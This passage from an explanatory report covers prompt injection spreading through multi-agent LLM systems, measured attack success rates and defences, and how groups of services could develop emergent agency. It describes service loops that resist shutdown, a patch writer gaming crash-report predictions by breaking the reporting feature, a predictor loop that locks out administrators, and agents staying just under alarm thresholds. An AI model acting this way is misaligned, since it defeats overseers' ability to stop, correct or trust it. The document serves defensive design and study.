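Once an injected instruction takes over one agent, it can spread through that agent's normal messages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the channels between agents, because the compromised agent relays the instruction. It cites an experiment in which one doctored image compromised more than a million agents as they passed it to one another.

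Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how often such attacks work in a smaller system. They built six agents to analyse financial documents, then tried 14 kinds of injection, with 50 variants of each. They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role. The agents' prompts already told them to reject unauthorised requests.

| Where the attack entered | Success against prompts alone | Success against four added defences |
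|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 19% | 3.8% |
| Results from tools, such as retrieved documents | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination of the work | 28% | 3.4% |

The added defences were signed messages, a filter at every agent's boundary, tool permissions limited to each agent's role, and a monitor for unusual communication. They slowed the system by only about 5%. Paul and Nandy report that overall success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, although averaging the category rates, as for the first figure, gives 3.2%.

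Both figures probably overstate how well the defences work. The attack texts were fixed, but real attackers can adapt, and the paper cites a review in which adaptive attacks beat leading defences more than 85% of the time. The undefended rates may be too high for current systems, because the agents ran on older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3) and the paper reports the worst result of the three. The most dependable finding is that limiting tool permissions outside the prompt blocked every attempt to use a tool the agent was not supposed to have.

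Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when an attacker has already taken over the agent that approves tasks. In their system, a supervisor passes each task to a researcher, a validator and finally an executor, which can change a database of emails. They replaced the validator with a program that forged an approval for every task. Without further protection, the executor carried out every unsafe task. When it checked each approval for itself, it carried out none, although the validator was still forging approvals.

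The executor required a signed token for the particular task, which showed who had given approval but not whether the approval was right. It also checked whether a separate policy allowed the action. In a smaller test, the researchers gave the attacker the signing key. The token then gave no protection, but the policy check still blocked every unsafe action.

The parser company's deployer should therefore enforce its own rules as well as check the tester's signature. For example, it could refuse any change to source files other than the one named in the scanner's form. A repair that needed changes to several files would then have to wait for a person, but the weakened safety check would get through only if it was in the same file as the flaw.

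The experiment's perfect score depended on a perfect policy. Safin and colleagues first used a policy based on their own labels for the 60 tasks, then wrote a separate one that happened to agree with every label. The result shows that a simple program can enforce a good policy even when an agent is compromised, but it is little evidence of how easily a company could write such a policy for messier work.

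They also hid a forged approval in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. This never caused an unsafe action, even without the executor's checks, but it caused the validator to block about half of the legitimate tasks. Adding a model that removed false claims of approval reduced that share to 7%. An attacker who cannot take over a service may still be able to stop it from working, which in the parser example would leave real flaws open.

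*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studied teams of robots controlled by a language model and found that using a separate model call for each robot made attacks less successful but did not eliminate them. Agents that run separately still exchange messages, and those messages can carry the attack.

### Separating plans from untrusted data

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a stricter design called CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted material. A conventional interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any action that the security policy forbids for values from that source.

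In the parser example, the planning model would decide on the steps (find the flaw, repair it, test the repair and release it) before any model opened the customer's file. Text in the file could not add a step or choose a different tool, but it could still affect the values that pass through the plan, including the repair itself. The interpreter would record that the repair depends partly on an untrusted file, and a strict policy would require a person to approve it. The company could avoid some of these approvals by using the fixed form, since so little of the file can get through it.

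CaMeL is less suited to work where each step depends on the result of the last. A responder following an intruder through a network, for example, cannot write its whole plan in advance.

*When Child Inherits* (2026) reports that the CaMeL defence achieved provable security on 67% of the tasks in *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which agents complete realistic tasks while some of their tools return malicious data. Unprotected agents also fail some of these tasks, so the defence does not account for all of the remaining third. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o with no defence completed about 61% of the tasks under one kind of attack, and adding a detector for injected text cut this to 32%. The same paper found that some of the benchmark's attacks overwrite information the agent needs, which makes the task impossible to complete. These experiments used different set-ups, so they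 do not show exactly how many tasks agents fail because of CaMeL.

Whichever defences it uses, the company needs to examine permissions across the whole chain. It can list everything each service reads and writes, including logs and shared files, and draw an arrow wherever one service reads what another writes. It can then mark the inputs that outsiders can influence and the outputs that change live systems. A short program can find every path from those inputs to those outputs, much as Bishop's rules do. Every such path should include either a person who reviews the result or at least one link that carries only values a conventional program has checked.

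The company should repeat the analysis whenever a permission changes. If an engineer lets the patch writer read the scanner's log for debugging, the form no longer protects the patch writer, because the log may contain the attacker's text. Systems in which agents start new agents are harder to analyse, since the arrows change while the system runs. *When Child Inherits* studies how one injection spreads through such systems, and proposes a central registry of the resources each role may use. A rule that new agents never get more permissions than the registry allows would keep the analysis manageable.

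### Whether a single agent leaks less

A single general agent has no hand-offs to exploit, and it keeps track of where it found each piece of text. In a composed system, the patch writer receives the attacker's instruction inside a report that the company's own checker has confirmed. A general agent would have read that instruction in a stranger's file and might be less likely to follow it.

But the company has already given that agent every permission the attacker wants. If the agent follows the instruction once, it can write and release the harmful change without needing a second service to accept it.

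Paul and Nandy's rates give a rough idea of the difference between a single agent and a chain of services. If an attack has a 43% chance of getting past a model that reads an outside file, and a 31% chance of spreading from there to the next service, then 43% of attacks would succeed against a single agent. About 13% would get through a chain of two services if the two steps were independent, though they probably would not be independent if both services used the same model. An attacker can also try repeatedly. After ten different files, the chance of at least one success would be over 99% for the single agent and about 76% for the chain.

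Dividing the work between services therefore gives little lasting protection if they exchange free text. It helps mainly because the company can restrict what passes between them. A general agent reads the stranger's file and decides what to release in the same run, so the company has no hand-off to restrict. The company could put a design like CaMeL around the agent, but this would divide the agent into parts with different permissions.

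For some tasks, there is no good way to keep hostile text from passing between services. A responder has to read logs that contain text the intruder chose and act on them within seconds. Replacing the logs with a form that lists an address or an account name may leave out the detail that reveals what the intruder is doing. The company therefore has to accept that hostile text may influence the responder, and limit the responder's permissions to actions that people can quickly undo.

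## Can a system of services become an agent?

Limiting a responder's permissions does not limit what several services do together. Each service may stay within its permissions while the whole system behaves as if it had a goal. *Emergent agency* is goal-directed behaviour of a whole system that none of its parts was designed to have. If it appeared among the company's services, the company would again face the problem it divided the work to avoid.

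### Four things people call emergent agency

| What happens | Example at the parser company |
|---|---|
| Somebody assembles an agent from services | An engineer gives the orchestrator control of every service and tells it to keep all products secure indefinitely |
| A loop acts like an agent, though nobody planned it | Services that repair one another keep running after an engineer tries to stop them |
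| One component learns a goal | Training rewards the orchestrator for finished repairs, and it starts to avoid the people who delay them |
| Selection keeps whatever persists | The company tries many configurations and keeps the ones with the fewest interruptions |

An agent assembled from services is hardly emergent, because somebody chose to build it. People can abandon the bounded-service design, but that doesn't show the design fails. A component that learns a goal of its own is more worrying, though Drexler's cross-checks and limited permissions are meant to contain untrustworthy components. For example, a patch writer with its own goal still cannot release anything. A powerful orchestrator, however, might have permissions that let it act on such a goal.

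The company tests each service at its own job and infers that the system is safe. Unplanned loops and selection would undermine this design, because in an unplanned loop every service can pass its test while the system misbehaves.

Selection can favour such loops without anyone noticing. Suppose the company starts with 100 configurations, 10 of which happen to be hard to switch off, and every month it drops some that had interruptions. If it keeps 95% of the hard-to-stop configurations and 80% of the others each month, about five hard-to-stop configurations and six others remain after a year. The hard-to-stop share has risen from 10% to nearly half, although nobody wanted that property.

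### Tendencies without a will

Drexler saw no clear boundary between agents and non-agents, so he wanted two kinds of research on emergent agency. One would help engineers build stable and transparent systems, and the other would use theories of agents to work out which systems might start to act like agents.

He still thought this problem was easier to solve than confining a powerful agent. Developers can notice which arrangements of stable components behave unexpectedly and avoid them, whereas a self-modifying general agent might work against its developers. The comparison is reasonable, but it uses the worst kind of agent. The company's alternative is a rented general agent under controls like Nadella's, which is much less frightening. Developers also have to notice the unexpected behaviour before it does serious harm.

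Theorists of AI risk argue that many long-term goals give an agent the same intermediate aims: to preserve itself, protect its goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Drexler accepted that a large system of services would tend towards all five. For example, self-driving cars avoid destroying themselves, and security services protect other software from tampering. He called these tendencies *tropisms*, the biological term for responses such as a plant's growth towards light. The world economy has all of them, and Drexler thought that it might be useful to think of the economy as having a will, but that this would not make it equivalent to an agent.

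The distinction between a will and a tropism matters because an agent with a will can plan around obstacles. A tropism is only a response to immediate conditions, though it can still do a lot of damage.

### An orchestrator that is already an agent

A simpler objection from critics of the services model is that an orchestrator is already a general agent, with the services as its tools, if it keeps a memory of its earlier work, has an objective that never ends and can start services at any time. Ngo raised similar doubts about the orchestrator.

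Drexler answered that coordination also divides into bounded tasks, such as asking users what they want, choosing services, supplying resources and checking quality. The critics are right about the orchestrator they describe, but the company can avoid building it by removing any of the three ingredients.

| Ingredient | How to remove it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Delete the orchestrator's notes after each job | It may repeat approaches that failed |
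| Standing objective | Give it one flaw report and a deadline | Somebody has to choose the next job |
| Power to start services | Let it request runs, which a script checks against a fixed list | It cannot improvise |

The standing objective is probably the best one to remove, because an orchestrator has little reason to keep itself running after its job ends. The company also has to be careful about how jobs follow one another, because if a script starts a new job every minute and passes on the notes from the last one, the orchestrator effectively has a standing objective again.

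### Three services that resist being switched off

An unplanned loop does not need an orchestrator, or even AI. Suppose the company protects its servers with three simple services:

- The *restorer* replaces any altered system file with a backup copy.
- The *restarter* starts any defensive service that has stopped.
- The *allocator* moves computing power to whatever is under attack.

Once a minute, the operating system reads a start-up file and launches the restarter if it is not already running.

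When the restorer begins undoing a legitimate update, an engineer tries to switch off all three services. The engineer stops the restorer, but the restarter starts it again within ten seconds. The engineer then stops the restarter and deletes its entry from the start-up file. The restorer puts the entry back, and the operating system launches the restarter again.

The allocator treats the stopped services and altered files as signs of an attack and gives the other two services more computing power, so the restarter now checks every two seconds instead of every ten. The engineer could still succeed by stopping the restorer, stopping the restarter before its next check and then deleting the entry, but the first failed attempt has made this much harder.

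None of the services has the goal of keeping the system on, and each is doing its job correctly, but an observer might think that the system wanted to stay on. It resists shutdown because the restorer and the restarter protect each other, and the allocator only strengthens that resistance. Without the restorer, the engineer could delete the start-up entry, stop the restarter and then turn off the rest.

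The company can remove the effect by changing what the services treat as normal. It keeps a list of services that should be running and an approved version of every system file, stored where none of the three services can change them. The restarter starts only services on the list, the restorer restores only approved versions, and the allocator gives no power to anything off the list. To switch the services off, the engineer approves a start-up file without the restarter's entry, takes all three services off the list and stops them. Until the engineer stops the restorer, it would remove the old entry if anything put it back.

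The list must also cover whatever the services have started elsewhere. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that overseers who want to interrupt a group of agents need a reliable record of every process the agents have delegated, and a safe way to resume the work if the interruption was a mistake.

An easy off switch also helps attackers, who would like to disable the defences first. The company could require two people to sign any change to the list, but an emergency shutdown would then take longer.

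The company can find many of these loops in advance using the map of what each service reads and writes. For example, the restorer can change the restarter's start-up file, and the restarter can start the restorer, so the arrows between them on the map form a circle. Wherever services can start, repair or supply one another in a circle, the company needs an off switch that none of them can change.

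### When a group counts as an agent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how mutual reliance of this kind could give a group a goal of self-preservation that none of its members has. It distinguishes emergent dangerous abilities from emergent dangerous goals, and attributes a goal to a group only when doing so helps predict the group's behaviour. For example, people can predict a termite colony's behaviour quite well by assuming that the colony wants to build a mound, even though a single termite may not act as if it wants to.

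There was little evidence of emergent agency in advanced AI when that report appeared in February 2025. It cites simple robots, modelled on termites, that build large structures without central control. But it reports no known case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and no known case in any system that posed an obvious risk. The swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face is a more recent candidate. However, if the agents all started with the same task, the swarm's goal did not emerge from the group.

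Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn the idea of prediction into a mathematical test. They start with a detailed model of what each part decides and how the decisions affect one another. They then ask whether a simpler model with a single decision-maker captures the same causes and effects, including what happens when somebody intervenes. In their main version of the test, the decision-maker must always choose a policy that gives the highest expected value of some goal:

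chosen policy = the policy with the highest expected value, given how everything else behaves

Even a rock counts as an agent if the goal can be to maximise a quantity that never changes, because anything does that perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations.

The main example is the *actor-critic* method, a common way to train AI systems. An actor tries to choose actions that a critic will rate highly, while the critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. Neither aims at the reward itself, but together they behave like a single agent that does.

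The company could build something similar by accident. Suppose it trains a critic to predict how many crash reports customers will send after each patch, and trains its patch writer to get low predictions. The two together will search for patches that reduce crash reports, and a patch can do that by breaking the feature that sends them. The company can lower this risk by judging patches in its own tests, where it can count the crashes directly.

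The three services that resist shutdown do worse on the test, because an agent whose goal was to keep running would sometimes act differently. Suppose the engineer announces a noon shutdown in a file the services can read. The restarter could start spare copies of all three beforehand, but it does nothing until something stops. Or suppose a file has been altered, and its approved version contains an error that would crash the restarter. An agent trying to survive would leave the altered file alone, but the restorer puts the faulty version back. Although the engineer cannot turn the services off, they are reacting to events in fixed ways rather than pursuing survival as a goal.

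### Abilities that no member has

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider much larger systems, and suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, one agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and an orchestrator combines the results into a financial report that none of them could produce alone.

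The change could be gradual, as agents acquire more skills, or sudden, if somebody introduced an orchestrator that was much better at matching tasks to agents. A central orchestrator might not be necessary, because agents could find and hire one another directly. People could also do narrow jobs within a system that sets its own objectives.

To detect a patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues would watch for groups of agents that routinely solve problems across many fields that no member can solve alone. They would also track how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. The parser company's services already meet part of the first criterion, because no single service can take a suspected flaw in the code all the way to a released fix. That criterion must therefore rely mainly on the breadth of the problems to distinguish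 a patchwork AGI from an ordinary system of services.

These signs concern ability and coordination, but a group can be very capable without having a goal of its own. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes them without experiments to show that they would give enough warning. Like Drexler, it argues that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single agent, because people can observe and regulate what passes between agents more easily than what happens inside a model.

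### Experiments with groups of language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether groups of language models act as more than a collection of individuals. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

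If all ten made the same guess, their total would be a multiple of ten, so they could never hit a target of 104. They would also tend to overshoot in one direction and then the other. To succeed reliably, they had to behave differently from one another while working towards the same total.

Riedl looked for *synergy*, which is information that several parts give together but none gives alone. The two machines that leak secrets only when an observer compares their odd-or-even announcements are a pure example. One of Riedl's tests used this score:

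score = what the group's current error tells us about its next error − the sum of what each agent's guess tells us about it

A positive score means the whole predicts its own future better than the separate parts do. The score can miss synergy when agents duplicate one another, because adding up the parts counts the same information several times.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The last column of the table shows whether the guesses of three agents, taken together, helped predict the group's next error.

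| Instructions | Evidence of synergy in the group | Stable coordination among three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game only | Very strong | None found |
| Rules and a different personality for each agent | Very strong | None found |
| Personalities and an instruction to think about what others might do | Weaker, but still significant | Very strong |

The instruction to think about others made the groups behave more like coordinated units, mainly because pairs of agents aligned their behavior with the group's. It did not significantly change how often the groups succeeded. Neither synergy nor duplication alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need complementary roles as well as a shared aim.

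Three other capable models gave similar results, while a small Llama model mostly failed to coordinate. Agents running on the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly, partly about what the other agents were thinking.

This is good evidence of coordination but offers little evidence about emergent goals, because Riedl gave the agents their goal. It comes from a single simple game and from models that are now old, and most of the measures cover only two or three agents at a time. The evidence is also much stronger for the groups pooled together than for any one group. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on the score above, fewer than the 5% expected by chance alone. The pooled result was very strong, probably because many groups leaned slightly in the same direction. A company with one system could not rely on this test to tell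 whether its services were coordinating.

The agents in the experiment coordinated without exchanging messages, using only feedback that they all received. If the company's services all read the same dashboard of outages, they may likewise adjust to one another through it, even if the company has closed every other channel. The company should therefore include shared scores and dashboards in its map of information flows.

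A later paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), proposes calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about the outcome that they do not carry separately. The paper reinterprets existing experiments, including Riedl's, and does not report a new one with groups of agents.

The proposal would make vague claims about emergence testable, but it raises problems for the company. Identical parts that behave identically can only duplicate one another, so synergy requires parts that differ. The diversity that Drexler wanted as protection against collusion therefore also makes synergy possible. The full calculation is also intractable with six or more parts, and the parser system has six, counting the orchestrator. Researchers can use shortcuts, but they still have to choose what counts as a part,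 which outcome matters and how far ahead to look, and those choices may affect the answer.

Synergy is also a poor test of agency, because the two counting machines have it and nobody would call them an agent. Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since very simple systems can produce it.

### A predictor inside a loop

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the most important design choice is where to place control. In most current agents, a language model produces text, and ordinary software around it controls which tools are available, what is kept in its memory, when to retry and when to stop. The paper compares this division to Descartes' split between mind and body. An animal's brain has no such division, because it evolved to control a body and makes predictions for that purpose.

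Bounded services leave control with people and ordinary software rather than the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* counts Drexler's services among such systems, along with *Scientist AI*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. A Scientist AI would explain the world and state how uncertain it was, without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it for research and as a guardrail against AI systems that pursue goals.

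A model that only predicts can nevertheless become part of an agent. Suppose the company asks a predictor how likely a server is to stay online for the next hour after each of three actions:

| Action | Predicted chance that the server stays online |
|---|---|
| Restart the server | 60% |
| Block the intruder's address | 80% |
| Lock every administrator's account | 90% |

A short script then carries out the action with the highest number, sends the result to the predictor and queries it again. The predictor outputs its true estimates and has no goals, but the script locks out everyone who could have switched it off. Unlike the three services that resist shutdown, this loop changes its behaviour whenever a different action would serve the goal better. By the standard of Jørgensen and colleagues, it is much closer to being an agent, even though almost all of its intelligence comes from the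 predictor.

A pure predictor is therefore not an agent by itself, but the loop around it may become one. The company can make the loop safer by limiting the script to actions that people can quickly undo, or by having a person choose. Having a person choose is not a complete safeguard, because a system that only gives advice can still influence what people believe and which options they consider. If the operators accept every recommendation, the system is in effect choosing the actions. The company can check for this by occasionally planting a bad recommendation and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

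Using the predictor as a guardrail is safer because it can then only block actions that others propose, but the company should still limit how often an agent can try again. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 100 different versions of a harmful action has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. This can happen without the agent intending it, because retrying until something passes selects for the guardrail's mistakes.

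Control can also move into the model over time. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding the results of long sequences of tool use, so the models learn when to retry, what to remember and when to stop. Ordinary software used to handle those decisions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this shift will continue unless people deliberately resist it, because it improves performance. The paper makes an argument about design and does not measure the shift. If it is right, though, the company could upgrade only the model in its orchestrator and end up with something much more like an agent. The company should keep its stopping rules and retry limits in ordinary software and test them after every upgrade.

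### Signs that a system has agency

The company can look for agency by changing a copy of the system's surroundings and watching how it responds.

| What the company does | A system without agency | A system with agency |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the usual way to get a result | Fails or repeats the same step | Finds another way to the same result |
| Announces a shutdown an hour ahead | Carries on until the shutdown | Prepares for it, for instance by starting spare copies |
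| Makes the usual response backfire | Responds as usual | Changes its response |
| Ends the task | Stops | Keeps collecting information or permissions |
| Reveals the level of activity that sets off an alarm | Behaves as before | Keeps its activity just below that level |

The last test draws on a warning from Tomašev and colleagues that advanced agents may learn to stay just under fixed alarm thresholds. The researchers recommend changing the thresholds and keeping them secret.

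The company should worry when several different actions serve a goal that nobody assigned, such as keeping the orchestrator running or avoiding review. A single response is weak evidence of such a goal. For example, a responder that finds a second way to block an intruder is only doing its job well.

If that happens, engineers can replace one component at a time. If the behaviour disappears when they put another developer's model in the orchestrator, the original model had probably learned a goal. If it continues whichever model they use, the cause is more likely the way the services are connected, and they should look for a loop.

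These tests work best on simple services, which behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. A capable model may recognise a staged shutdown and comply for that reason, so passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. The company should also study the records of real outages, upgrades and cancelled jobs, because those events weren't tests. If services have repeatedly come back after engineers stopped them, or cancelled jobs have kept using computing power, the company should find out why before giving the system more permissions.
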